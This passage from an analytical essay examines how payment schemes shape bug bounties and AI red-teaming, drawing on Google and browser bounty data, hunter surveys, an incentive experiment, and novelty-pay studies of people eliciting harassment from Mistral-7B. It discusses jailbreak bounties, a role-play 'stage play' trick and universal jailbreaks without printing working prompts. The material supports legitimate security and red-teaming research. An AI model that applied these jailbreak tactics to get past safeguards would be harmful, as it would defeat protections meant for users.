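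If a few professionals switched from other companies' bounties to Google's, Google gained at their expense, and the total effort going into security didn't increase. A buyer might not mind, but other buyers could raise their own prices in response, and the data can't show how much of the gain would then remain.

It is also uncertain how long the gain lasts. Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports seemed to decline later in 2025, possibly because testers had already found the more accessible ones. The later figures are hard to interpret, because by then AI tools for finding bugs had spread and other companies had raised their rewards. Within the original period, the increases might have come partly from a separate bounty that Google opened for its cloud products in October 2024. When the researchers removed all cloud bugs, the increase in the total disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 bugs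 and exceptional reports remained.

Most of the researchers work for Google and used its private data, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis. They also leave open whether Google's own engineers would have found the same high-value bugs, which affects how much the extra reports were worth. Still, the study gives fairly strong evidence that, for software, raising all rewards is an expensive way to get more bug reports, while raising the top ones can redirect skilled people towards better targets.

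### Firefox's flat fee and Chrome's sliding scale

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) comes closer to testing a flat fee. It examined three years of bounties for two web browsers, Firefox and Chrome. Mozilla paid a fixed amount for Firefox bugs, while Google paid small amounts for most Chrome bugs and much larger ones for a few. Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs* gives the rates as $3,000 for Firefox and between $500 and $10,000 for Chrome.

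| Browser | Total paid | Bounties | Average per bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | about $580,000 | 501 | about $1,160 |
| Firefox | about $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 |

Google bought more than two and a half times as many bugs for almost the same money. Infopackets attributes the popularity of Google's scheme to the chance of a large payout. If that is right, testers accepted a lower average reward for a chance at $10,000.

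However, the number of bounties doesn't measure how serious the bugs were. Google's low average bounty suggests that many of its 501 were modest. Firefox had far more critical vulnerabilities than Chrome over the period, though Finifter and colleagues attribute that to how the two browsers work internally. The two programmes also accounted for similar shares of the vulnerabilities that each company patched, at 28% for Chrome and 24% for Firefox. The browsers differ in so many ways that nobody can separate the effect of the payment scheme from everything else. The comparison suggests that graded pay needn't put testers off, but it doesn't show that graded pay gets them to find more serious flaws.

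Firefox's fee was also not completely flat. When Mozilla replaced it in 2015, it explained that vulnerabilities rated high or critical had earned $3,000, while moderate ones had normally earned nothing. That minimum kept testers from making a living on trivial bugs, but it didn't make a critical vulnerability worth more effort than the easiest one that would rate as high. Under the new rules, the reward depended on severity, the quality of the report and how clearly an attacker could exploit the flaw. Some moderate bugs also began to earn between $500 and $2,000. Mozilla had extended the range of rewards both upward and downward, which gave testers a reason to look for more serious flaws and also a new reason to submit lesser ones.

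Chromium Blog's *Chromium Vulnerability Rewards Program* (2012) reported a sharp drop in bugs submitted by outsiders, which Google took as a sign that the remaining ones were harder to find. Google responded by adding bonuses of at least $1,000 for bugs that were particularly exploitable, affected other products as well, or were in parts of the code where people rarely found any. The last of these bonuses rewards difficulty directly. Google applied the bonuses to some old reports as examples. One tester's $1,000 for a flaw in the PDF viewer, which Google considered one of its more secure components, became $2,000. Another's $1,000 became $4,000 because his flaw was exploitable and was in code that many other programs used.

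### Testers who ignore the top prize

Raising the top payment motivates only testers who think they could earn it. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of software bug hunters and interviews with 24 of them. Three interviewees chose programmes mainly for their payments for low- and medium-severity bugs, because they thought they were unlikely to find anything more severe. Another three specialised in severe bugs and cared mostly about the top rates. The interviews were open-ended and not everyone discussed every subject, so these counts are evidence that both kinds of hunter exist, but not of how common either is.

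One hunter preferred a programme without "really huge payouts" because he knew the software well and could submit more bugs. He was making the same calculation as in the time example. Seven interviewees said that a table of prices was a poor guide to what they would earn, because so much depended on how many bugs they could expect to find. This fits the larger survey, in which 159 hunters rated the range of systems they could test as the most important factor in choosing a programme, ahead of the expected reward and the price table.

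Many hunters also have too little time for long searches. Of those 159 people, 87 spent ten hours a week or less on bug bounties. A flaw that takes 40 hours to find would take them at least four weeks, and they might earn nothing from it even then. Several interviewees kept a full-time job because bounty income was so irregular. A buyer who wants part-time testers to attempt hard problems may have to pay them for progress along the way, and a higher final payment might do little to help them.

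Eight interviewees said other motives mattered more to them than money, but those motives don't always help the buyer. One of the eight liked finding as many bugs as possible and sometimes sought out programmes that paid nothing, because vulnerabilities there were easy to find.

### Prices in AI bounties

The AI bounties described so far have changed their rewards, but always alongside other changes. Anthropic raised its top reward while replacing the safeguards under test, and OpenAI doubled its biology reward as it made that programme permanent. A proper test would change only the reward and keep the model, the rules and the pool of testers the same. Without such a test, Google's elasticities are the closest evidence, but they come from a market where minor bugs run out and engineers can usually agree on what counts as one bug.

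Testers in the OLMo bounty at DEF CON went after the easier money. The bounty offered $50 for a single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure, so the larger award paid better for the time only if it took less than ten times as long, and participants turned to mass-producing jailbreaks. Because the panel changed both what it would accept and what it would pay, the episode illustrates the incentive but can't be used to measure its effect.

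In *IH-Challenge*, workers made extra attempts against the hardened models, which is evidence against the idea that a fee per finding draws testers to easy findings. But the organisers had assigned the targets, so the result suggests that assigning hard targets can keep people working on them. It is only weak evidence of what testers would choose for themselves.

The break-even formula gives a rough idea of what a universal jailbreak should cost. Testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on Anthropic's early classifiers without a full success. Assuming successes arrive at random at a steady rate, a true rate above one per 1,575 hours would have given testers less than a 5% chance of finding none. At the programme's average of about $20 an hour, 1,575 hours of work costs about $31,500, while the top reward at the time was $15,000.

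So a tester paid only for winning outright would have averaged less than $20 an hour. Partial awards made up the difference. Anthropic's current maximum of $35,000 is slightly above the $31,500, but the latter is only a minimum for the old system. Testers may need far more hours against the newer safeguards, or fewer with better tools. The assumption of a steady rate is also crude, because a handful of experts probably have most of the chance of success.

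A higher payment may also do nothing if testers think the task is hopeless. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on Mechanical Turk in which larger bonuses were effective if workers believed extra effort would help. A tester who believes she can break the safeguards in a month may give up her evenings for $50,000, but doubling the prize won't persuade her if she thinks nobody can break them.

### Severity tiers and the temptation to exaggerate

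A buyer can correct the original example by keeping the $200 fee for minor flaws and paying $8,000 for serious ones. The tester then earns $200 an hour either way and can choose between them on other grounds. The buyer does not need to know how long each flaw took to find. A serious flaw found in an hour is still worth $8,000 to the buyer, and it does not matter if nobody looks for trivial flaws that take 40 hours to find and earn only $200.

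Seven of the bug hunters who spoke to Akgul and colleagues thought that pay should reflect their effort as well as the outcome. Their view is understandable, since they may work for weeks without a fee, but a buyer who paid by effort would reward slow testers and have to trust the hours they reported. Google's bonus for bugs in well-tested code was a better compromise, because Google could check where a bug was without asking how long it took to find.

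Within each tier, though, the fee is still flat. If every serious flaw earns $8,000, testers will look for the easiest flaw that qualifies as serious. More tiers would reduce the problem, but testers and buyers would have more boundaries to argue about.

The gap between tiers also gives testers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a tester has a minor flaw worth $200 and could describe it as a serious one. If triage sees through this and simply pays her the $200, she has lost nothing by trying. A stricter buyer might pay nothing at all for an exaggerated report. An honest report then earns $200 and an exaggerated one earns $8,000 multiplied by the chance that triage believes it. These are equal when that chance is

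$200 ÷ $8,000 = 2.5%

A tester who cares only about the money will exaggerate if she can fool triage more than once in 40 attempts. If the buyer cut the top price to $1,000, she would need to fool triage one time in five, but then a serious flaw that takes 40 hours would earn $25 an hour and she would go back to minor ones. The same gap in price that makes serious work worthwhile makes exaggeration worthwhile, so a buyer with steep tiers also has to invest in careful triage. (How often testers exaggerate in practice, and what that costs, is a matter for the later discussion of cheap reports.)

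Software companies that pay for bug reports have several defences against testers who overstate a flaw's severity. One is to not let the tester's own rating decide the price. According to Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program*, testers may take part in rating a Firefox bug, but a Mozilla committee makes the final decision. Another is to require evidence that would be hard to produce for a lesser flaw. Google required testers to demonstrate the exploit to earn its exploitability bonus in 2012. Such demonstrations also take time, so honest testers need a higher fee before they will pursue a serious flaw.

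A buyer can also define the top tier by a boundary that an engineer can check. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) reserves Firefox's highest reward for attacks that take control of the browser's unsandboxed parent process, the part with the most access to the user's computer. Flaws that only read memory, or that spread from one sandboxed process to another, no longer qualify. Mozilla also pays only for bugs that come with a simple, reproducible test case. Under these rules, a tester can't argue her way into the top tier, because an engineer can check whether the attack reaches the parent process.

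Jailbreaks have no such boundary. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks depends on reviewers' judgement, so a tester can argue for a generous rating, and two honest reviewers could disagree. Results on OpenAI's and Anthropic's fixed sets of biology questions are easier to check, but testers can tailor their submissions to the grader, as they did with Anthropic's early rubric.

The buyer also has an incentive to downgrade findings, since every downgrade saves it money. Of the 24 hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 16 recalled disagreeing with a company's evaluation of a bug, often about its severity or whether it counted. Five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying them. One described companies that fixed the bug, lowered its severity, paid less than he expected and then stopped answering. These are the hunters' accounts, and the companies might dispute them.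 In the larger survey, hunters ranked disappointing responses, such as downgraded severity, as their second-biggest problem, after companies that replied slowly or not at all.

Such suspicions make a top price worth less to an honest tester. If she expects the buyer to downgrade half of all serious flaws to the $200 tier, the $8,000 price is worth $4,100 to her on average. For her 40 hours of work, that is $102.50 an hour, about half of what she could earn from the minor flaws.

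## Does pay per finding narrow what testers try?

A tester who has found one working attack can submit it again in new wording, or she can stop earning for a while and look for a different one. Her choice has little to do with how hard the flaws are to find. Economists call these options exploitation and exploration, but "reuse" is clearer than "exploitation" here because "exploit" has another meaning in security.

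Suppose the buyer pays $200 per confirmed violation, and the tester's stage-play trick yields two violations an hour. If she has 40 hours, she can earn $16,000 by writing plays. If she spends the first ten hours looking for another trick and fails, she has 30 hours left for plays and earns $12,000. If she finds a trick that works twice as fast, she earns $24,000. The search is worth the gamble if

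chance of success > hours of search ÷ (hours left afterwards × (speed-up − 1))

The speed-up here is 2, so she needs a chance better than 10 ÷ (30 × 1), or one in three. With 100 hours instead of 40, she would only need a chance better than one in nine, so shorter contests favour reuse.

Now suppose the new trick would be as fast as the plays. She would earn $12,000 whether or not she found it, so she shouldn't look for it even if she were certain to succeed. But a second trick may reveal a weakness that nobody knew about, and its first example could easily be worth more to the buyer than the 20 plays she would have written in those ten hours.

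This calculation assumes that the old trick keeps working and that the buyer keeps paying for it. If the developer trains the model to refuse the plays, or the buyer stops accepting them, she has to try something else. Anthropic's rule that a jailbreak must be "novel" has this effect, at least in principle.

### The lemonade stand experiment

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, concludes that an employer who wants someone to try untested methods should tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay for success in the long run. Ordinary pay for performance discourages experiments because an untested method will probably earn less than the familiar one at first. A fixed wage removes that penalty, but also the financial reason to work hard at finding something better.

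Manso also considers job security and timely feedback essential. Bug bounties tend to provide neither. They pay for each result separately, and the software bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues surveyed complained most about slow or missing replies.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory with a computer game in which people ran a lemonade stand for 20 periods. Each period, players chose the stand's location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, lemon content and sugar content, which allowed more than six million combinations. Everyone began with a letter from the previous manager, who described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district and admitted that he had never tried another location. The best location was the school, but a player who moved there had to change at least two other settings to match the old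 profits.

The players were in much the same position as a tester who already has a working jailbreak. They could adjust the manager's recipe for small gains or give up some income while they learned about another location. Ederer and Manso randomly assigned them to different pay schemes. Every 100 francs of game money was worth $1.

| Pay | Players | Share of periods 1–10 spent away from the business district | Share of players at the school in the last period | Average of each player's best profit in one period |
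|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per period | 51 | 60% | 60% | 128 francs |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | 117 francs |
| Half of the profits from periods 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | over 80% | 145 francs |

Players whose first ten periods didn't count towards their pay explored the most and did the best. Their lead over each of the other groups is too large to put down to chance. The evidence that a profit share is worse than a fixed wage is weaker. The gap between the 60% of fixed-wage players at the school and the 40% of profit-share players there has a p-value of 0.087, meaning that if the two schemes had the same effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time.

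The players on a fixed wage were less systematic. Only 55% of them carefully recorded their choices and profits in the table provided, compared with 82% of those who would earn a share of later profits. So a buyer who replaced pay per finding with a fixed wage might get more exploration, but some of it would be aimless.

Ederer and Manso also tried threatening players with dismissal. Another 71 players had the delayed profit share, but their game would end after ten periods if their profits by then were below 800 francs. Only 45% of them found the best location. Of 78 others who faced the same threat but would receive 250 francs if dismissed, 65% found it. An invitation-only bounty that quietly dropped testers who reported nothing in their first month would probably have a similar effect to the threat of dismissal.

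The experiment is good evidence that pay for performance can discourage exploration, but it took place in an hour-long game that the researchers designed to reward exploring. An economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*. The registry listed it as ongoing, with an end date in April 2026.

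The lemonade game also rewarded players for finding a better option, which a flat-fee bounty does not do. The school was more profitable than the business district, and players kept half of what they earned there during the periods that counted. With a flat fee, a new attack earns the same $200 as an old one. If the buyer paid nothing for the first week and full fees afterwards, the tester could spend that week exploring but would have little reason to, since she could return to her stage plays in the second week. Tolerating early failure helps only if she can expect to earn more for a new attack than for an old one.

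### Two experiments with pay for novelty

One way to provide that reward is to make the fee depend on how much a finding differs from earlier ones. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tried this in two online experiments, reported in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*. Their unfinished draft still contains reminders to the authors, and it gives the number of participants as "over 200" in some places and as 521 and 554 in another. A fuller version appeared as a joint chapter of Johannes Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026). The chapter keeps the larger figures, which fit its data. Each participant held three conversations, and the totals are 1,563 in the first experiment and 1,662 in the second, three times 521 and 554.

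The participants were in the United States and signed up through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They tried to get harassing text from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, an old model the researchers chose for its loose safeguards. OpenAI's moderation tool immediately scored each reply for harassment from 0 to 1.

The researchers also scored each reply for novelty, again from 0 to 1. They used a program that turns a text into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A reply's novelty score was its distance from the most similar reply that anyone in the same group had already obtained. Replies from the participant's current conversation didn't count, so she could refine an attack without lowering her novelty scores.

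One group earned a bonus for harassment alone, and the other for harassment and novelty together:

pay for harm = base pay + bonus × harassment

pay for novelty = base pay + bonus × harassment × novelty

Only the highest-paying reply from each conversation counted. Both groups saw their harassment scores as they worked, but only the group paid for novelty saw the novelty scores.

In the first experiment, the novelty score ranged from 0 to 1, so participants paid for novelty could never earn more than the others for the same harassment, and usually earned less. If they did worse, they might just have been less motivated. In the second experiment, three months later, the researchers rescaled the score to run from 1 to 2, so these participants could never earn less than the others.

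Changing the scale changes how much each kind of effort earns. For a reply with a novelty score of 0.37, roughly the average in the results, raising the harassment score by 0.1 adds 0.1 of the bonus in the group paid for harm. With pay for novelty on the 0-to-1 scale, the same improvement adds only 0.037. On the 1-to-2 scale, assuming the researchers just added one, the multiplier is 1.37 and the improvement adds 0.137. If harassment fell only because it paid less, it should have recovered in the second experiment.

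It didn't recover. The table gives average scores for the reply with the highest novelty-weighted harm in each conversation. Novelty-weighted harm is the harassment score multiplied by the novelty score, always on the original 0-to-1 novelty scale.

| Average score | Experiment 1, pay for harm | Experiment 1, pay for novelty | Experiment 2, pay for harm | Experiment 2, pay for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
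| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Novelty-weighted harm | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Testers paid for novelty-weighted harm produced about a fifth less of it. Harassment fell by 28% in the first experiment and 22% in the second, while novelty barely changed.

Before collecting the data, Rehse and colleagues predicted that novelty pay would raise novelty-weighted harm. Tests for a fall give p-values of 0.025 and 0.037 in the two experiments. Given that prediction, a test that allows for a difference in either direction is fairer, and it doubles the p-values to 0.050 and 0.074. Walter calls both doubled results significant, although the first is right on the usual cut-off of 0.05 and the second misses it. There is stronger evidence for the fall in harassment, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.016 on the stricter test. Both experiments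 found falls in both measures, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that this form of novelty pay didn't help.

Lower effort doesn't seem to explain the result. In the first experiment, participants paid for novelty sent slightly fewer messages, about 8.5 per conversation versus 9.3. In the second, the two groups sent almost the same number. The researchers think people struggled to pursue two goals at once. This fits the finding that the same tactics tended to produce less harassment when participants also had to think about novelty, though nobody measured their attention directly.

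The novelty score also gave participants little guidance. It showed when other people had already obtained something similar, but not where nobody had looked.

### What novelty pay did change

Paying participants for novelty made their messages more spread out in meaning than the other group's, but the difference was tiny. The average message was 0.3% further from the centre of its group in the first experiment and 0.2% further in the second. The difference was statistically clear only because there were so many messages, nearly 14,000 in the first experiment alone.

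Novelty pay looks better when the researchers discard harmless replies, which a buyer wouldn't pay for. They set four minimum harassment scores and compared the replies that reached each one.

| Minimum harassment score | Experiment 1: novelty-weighted harm, pay for harm → pay for novelty | Experiment 2: the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.172 → 0.197 | 0.183 → 0.181 |
| 0.25 | 0.241 → 0.269 | 0.252 → 0.245 |
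| 0.50 | 0.310 → 0.330 | 0.315 → 0.317 |
| 0.75 | 0.381 → 0.387 | 0.365 → 0.383 |

Novelty pay did better at the three lower minimums in the first experiment, but only at the highest in the second. The other differences could easily be due to chance. The novelty score alone rose more consistently, with a statistically clear increase in seven of the eight comparisons. With a minimum of 0.50, it was about 5% higher in the first experiment and 4% higher in the second.

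Walter's inference that novelty pay works better with a minimum level of harm is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The pay scheme affected which replies reached the minimum, so the researchers may have been comparing a smaller, more skilled set of participants in one group with a broader set in the other. In the first experiment, the replies that reached the minimum were more harassing in the group paid for novelty, which is odd because that scheme reduced harassment overall. The results are also averages per reply, so a buyer can't use them to determine which group would supply more usable findings in total. In a better test, researchers would announce the minimum in advance and pay nothing for replies below it.

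The draft by Rehse and colleagues also compares how much novelty-weighted harm each scheme produced per unit of bonus. Novelty pay did better in the first experiment and worse in the second, but the bonus formulas explain almost all of this result, so it isn't evidence that novelty pay made anyone a more efficient red teamer. In the first experiment, novelty pay gave exactly one unit of bonus for each unit of novelty-weighted harm. Under harm pay, a reply with novelty 0.37 produces 0.37 units per unit of bonus. Under the second experiment's novelty pay, which used the 1-to-2 scale, the same reply produces 0.37 ÷ 1.37, or 0.27.

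### Whether the participants were reusing attacks at all

Both groups in these experiments were paid by results. Without a group on a fixed wage, the experiments test one remedy for narrow searching but can't show how much of the narrowness comes from pay per finding. The bonus was also larger for a more harassing reply, unlike a flat fee. Only one reply per conversation counted, so a participant could profit from a good attack at most three times, while the tester with the stage plays could profit from hers 80 times in a week.

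Participants paid for harm used more tactics per conversation than those paid for novelty. They should have used fewer if payment for harm leads people to settle on whatever works best. A language model sorted participants' messages into tactics such as insults or role play. Conversations averaged 3.15 tactics with pay for harm and 2.81 with pay for novelty in the first experiment, and 3.23 and 2.99 in the second.

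Participants didn't settle on the most profitable tactics either. Hate speech, insults and calls for violence were the three most common tactics in every group. In the first experiment, participants paid for harm used hate speech in 46% of conversations. Yet these three tactics averaged harassment scores of only about 0.19 to 0.35. Role play averaged 0.52 with pay for harm, and asking the model for more examples or nastier versions averaged 0.55, but participants used both less often. Walter suggests that participants assumed they had to be abusive to get abuse back.

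Some of this gap may be misleading, because people are more likely to ask for a nastier version once the model has said something nasty. Still, the gap suggests that many testers stay narrow for a reason unrelated to fees. They begin with the attacks that seem obvious to them, and with roughly 28 messages across three conversations, they may never find a better one to reuse. A professional who works on the same model for weeks has more time to find a good attack and to get stuck reusing it.

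Another problem is that the researchers measured novelty by the meaning of the model's reply, not by the method that produced it. Suppose a tester uses a stage play to get insults about politicians, then the same kind of play to get insults about footballers. The second reply could score well for novelty, although the buyer has learned about the same trick twice. If she instead finds a completely different way to get the insults about politicians, the reply could score close to zero. In the first experiment, average novelty scores were between 0.33 and 0.43 for every tactic, so the score gave participants almost no reason to prefer an unusual tactic.

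A buyer who wants new attacks would have to judge the attack itself, and it is hard to tell whether two prompts exploit the same weakness. Paying for novel replies is easier to automate, and it may suit a buyer who wants to know how many kinds of harm a model will produce.

### Software bug hunters who move on

Software bounties limit the reuse of flaws because vendors fix them. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied the rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that discoveries usually surged within weeks of launch and then slowed. On average, bugs per week declined in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so the rate after ten weeks was about 40% of the rate in the first week.

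They also modelled what a hunter can expect from staying with one programme. Let k be the number of bugs she has found there. Her total reward grows roughly as k^1.40, because later bugs tend to pay more, but the frequency with which hunters get that far falls as k^−1.85. Maillart and colleagues multiply the two:

expected payoff in one programme ∝ k^1.40 × k^−1.85 = k^−0.45

Within one programme, a hunter's expected payoff for her tenth bug is about 35% of that for her first. Across all programmes together, the same calculation gives k^1.24 × k^−1.05 = k^0.19 for the kth bug, so the expected payoff for the tenth is about 55% higher than for the first. A hunter therefore has a financial reason to spread her work across companies.

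Hunters seem to act on this. In the researchers' simplest statistical model, each additional programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Other things may have changed in the same months, but this correlation is what one would expect if new programmes drew hunters away from old ones.

Maillart and colleagues had no data on how many hours hunters worked, so the decline within a programme might mean that the remaining bugs were harder to find, or that people got bored or heard of a better offer. The data also end in early 2016, long before AI tools for finding bugs became common.

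These hunters explored in the sense that they kept moving to new targets, but a hunter who specialises in cross-site scripting can look for it at one company after another. Maillart and colleagues note that hunters do specialise, some in particular programmes and others in particular kinds of vulnerability, and that competition strengthens the incentive to do so. Pay per finding can therefore spread testers across many targets while narrowing the methods each one uses.

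A buyer with a single product may get variety by recruiting different people. Maillart and colleagues found that the number of bugs in a programme grew slightly faster than the number of hunters, in proportion to the number of hunters raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters would have about 2.1 times as many bugs. They interpret this to mean that each hunter brings a particular set of skills, soon runs out of bugs those skills can reveal, and leaves others for people who think differently. Popular companies probably attract more hunters and also have more software to search, so the hunters' variety may not explain all of the relationship.

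When a software vendor fixes a bug, testers have a reason to look for a different one. This check is weaker for language models, because a tester can keep rewording a jailbreak long after a software vendor would have fixed the equivalent bug. She has less reason to move on while the rewordings still earn fees. Several models may also share a weakness, which would let her reuse the same jailbreak on a new target.

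### Reuse in AI competitions and bounties

The prize rules of the contest that Gray Swan hosted in spring 2025 could easily have narrowed what testers tried. Rewards for the number and speed of successful breaks favoured someone who had one good attack and applied it widely. Rewards for being first to break a target encouraged testers to try unbroken targets, but someone could still win them with an attack that had worked elsewhere.

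Reuse was clearer in the OLMo bounty at DEF CON, where participants mass-produced jailbreaks until the panel stopped accepting single prompts. At least one participant then demonstrated systematic failures. The panel's refusal to keep paying for single prompts may have influenced that change as much as the $500 reward did.

Paying per conversation, like paying per finding, rewards repetition. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their crowdworkers for every five conversations, whatever the model said in them. Workers paid this way earn more per hour by finishing conversations quickly, so they have a reason to reuse a script, and less reason than workers paid per finding to care whether it still works.

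Sometimes the buyer wants testers to reuse a jailbreak, since they can only show that it is universal by using it repeatedly. Anthropic's eight-level challenge offered twice as much for passing every level with a single jailbreak as for doing it with different ones. That makes sense if the greatest danger is a technique that an attacker could learn once and apply to everything. But it gives a tester who has one nearly universal jailbreak a strong reason to keep improving it, even if they would find several unrelated weaknesses in the same time.

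### Programs that attack language models

Developers also use programs to red team their models. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which one language model writes attacks, receives a numerical reward when an attack succeeds, and gradually becomes more likely to write whatever earned the reward. If the reward depends only on success, the attacking model tends to find a few prompts that work and then produce variations on them. This is a nearly pure example of the incentive's effect, because concern for reputation or money doesn't influence the model as it might a human tester.

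Researchers responded by adding a reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones. In some experiments this widened the range of attacks without making them less effective, a better result than Rehse and colleagues got with people. But according to *DiveR-CT*, a paper on making such programs more varied, rewards based on distance from past attacks lead to stagnation as the history grows. Once a program has tried thousands of prompts, nearly anything it writes will be close to one of them.

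In the novelty experiments, scores also fell as the pool of earlier replies grew, so early participants earned more than late ones for an identical reply. This is a minor unfairness in an experiment with a few hundred people, but in a bounty that stays open for years, newcomers could earn very little even for good work, unless the buyer compares each finding only with recent ones or with others of the same kind.

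The success of novelty rewards with programs is only weak evidence that they would work with people. A program can make many thousands of attempts and adjust slightly after each one, whereas the participants had about half an hour to learn what the two scores meant and how to raise both. People also have other reasons to explore. Some of the bug hunters who spoke to Akgul and colleagues valued other things more than money, and a curious tester may abandon a profitable attack because she is tired of it.

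Human testers can also leave, whereas an automated tester will keep working for whatever reward its designers choose. Bug hunters on HackerOne seem to have moved when another company offered them better prospects. When the reward depended on novelty as well as harm, a reply with typical novelty on the 0-to-1 scale received little more than a third of what it would have received for harm alone. A buyer who introduced that rule without raising the bonus might lose the testers it hoped to send in new directions.

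## Who should be paid when several testers report the same flaw?

Testers who start with the same obvious attacks will often find the same flaws. The buyer can pay everyone who reports a flaw, pay only the first person to report it, or split one reward among all of them. Bug bounties usually pay only the first, which saves money and gives testers less reason to look for easy flaws.

Suppose a buyer offers $200 per flaw and ten testers each spend a day on the same model. Each has a 50% chance of finding one easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding one hard flaw, whatever the others do. If the buyer pays everyone who reports a flaw, the easy flaw is worth $100 to each tester on average and the hard one $10.

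Now suppose it pays only the first report. Let n be the number of testers and q each tester's chance of finding the flaw. All of them miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the buyer pays one fee with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the testers are equally fast, each has the same chance of collecting it:

chance of collecting the fee = (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / n

This comes to 0.10 for the easy flaw and 0.04 for the hard one, or $20 and $8. The easy flaw's advantage falls from tenfold to 2.5-fold because a tester who finds it has only a 20% chance of having been first, compared with 80% for the hard one. The buyer's average bill for the two flaws falls from $1,100 to $280. Splitting the $200 equally would give the same averages, since the buyer's total payment would not change and the testers would still benefit equally.

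First-only pay also spreads testers across flaws. Once 20 people are looking for the easy flaw, each can expect $10 from it, the same as a tester would get from looking for the hard flaw alone. The 21st tester should therefore choose the hard one, if she knows how many people are looking for the easy one. But a tester who is always fastest has no such reason to switch, because she collects the fee whenever she finds the easy flaw. She can still expect $100 from it, however many others are looking.

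### Racing, thin reports and distrust

The quickest report may not be the most useful. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) describes hackers racing to submit reports that lack essential details. Someone who takes longer to explain the flaw properly then ends up submitting a duplicate. Developers who track ordinary software bugs, by contrast, encourage people to reproduce one another's reports. Reproduction is especially useful with a language model, because a second success is evidence that the first wasn't a rare answer.

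A lot of successful work also goes unpaid. The ten testers in the example make 5.5 discoveries on average and collect only 1.4 fees. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers in real bounties may spend weeks on the same bug, and only the first to submit it earns anything. Akgul and colleagues surveyed bug hunters, who ranked duplicates among the five biggest of 16 problems with bug bounties. Three interviewees thought duplicates were mainly a problem for people who went after easy bugs, and two avoided bugs they considered popular, as a buyer would hope.

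Another six blamed companies that were slow to fix bugs. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) gives some support for this. It studied reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and compared stable releases, which the public uses, with development releases, which mostly testers use.

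| Release | Average days to fix a flaw | Share of flaws that someone else also reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 81 | 8.6% |
| Chromium, development | 12 | 4.3% |
| Firefox, stable | 74 | 9.3% |
| Firefox, development | 103 | 12.4% |

In both browsers, the release with slower repairs had more repeat discoveries. Chromium's stable release also had many more outside testers than its development release, which could explain the difference in Chromium. The number of testers can't explain the difference in Firefox, whose development release had fewer outside testers than its stable one. Two comparisons are not much evidence, but if the pattern holds, a jailbreak that only retraining can fix will keep getting duplicate reports for a long time.

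The tester also has to trust the buyer when it calls her report a duplicate. Bugcrowd runs bounties for others, and its *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* defines a duplicate as a report of an issue that was "previously known or identified", which can include issues the buyer's own staff found. Insiders submitted 13,137 of the 25,358 valid Chromium reports that Atefi and colleagues collected, so a buyer can honestly reject a report because of an earlier one that no outsider has seen.

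Four of the hunters who spoke to Akgul and colleagues said it reassured them when a company added them to the original report, even if they earned nothing. This takes a software company little effort. The buyer of a jailbreak might hesitate to show one tester another's working attack, though a non-disclosure agreement should reduce the risk. Bugcrowd also advises companies to pay for a finding that causes them to make a change. This test is helpful for software, but it is harder to apply when the change is another round of training the developer had already planned.

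Some platforms penalise duplicates as well as leaving them unpaid. According to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a duplicate lowers the reporter's reputation score on HackerOne, which may affect whether she can join later bounties. In the paper's theoretical model, a company and outside hackers compete to find one vulnerability. Under some conditions, penalising duplicate and invalid reports leaves the company worse off, even though it receives fewer of them. Technology that processes reports more efficiently helps the company if it isn't too expensive. The model assumes that the company learns nothing new from duplicate and invalid reports, but duplicates can be informative, so the case against penalties may be stronger than the model implies.

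### A reward that rises until someone reports

Maillart and colleagues describe an alternative that Ozment proposed, in which the reward for a bug rises steadily until someone reports one, and only that first reporter is paid. A tester who has found a flaw can wait for a higher reward, but she risks losing it to someone who reports first.

Suppose the reward starts at $200 and rises by $100 a week. If p is the chance that someone else reports the flaw in the coming week, and the current reward is R, waiting another week is worth it when

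(1 − p) × (R + $100) > R

If the flaw is easy and p is above one in three, she should report it immediately and take the $200. If it is hard and p is 5%, she should wait 17 weeks, until the reward reaches $1,900. The buyer pays more for the harder flaw without having to judge how hard it was to find.

But the tester knows about the hard flaw for those 17 weeks, and the buyer doesn't. This is a serious drawback if attackers can already use the model. Maillart and colleagues add that the starting price and the rate of increase are difficult to set, because the buyer doesn't know how much work the search takes or how many people are competing.

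### How audit contests split the reward

Some of the most precise published rules for duplicate reports come from audit contests for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Companies hold these contests because a bug in a smart contract can let a thief take the money. Many people review the code for a limited time and share a pot of money for what they find.

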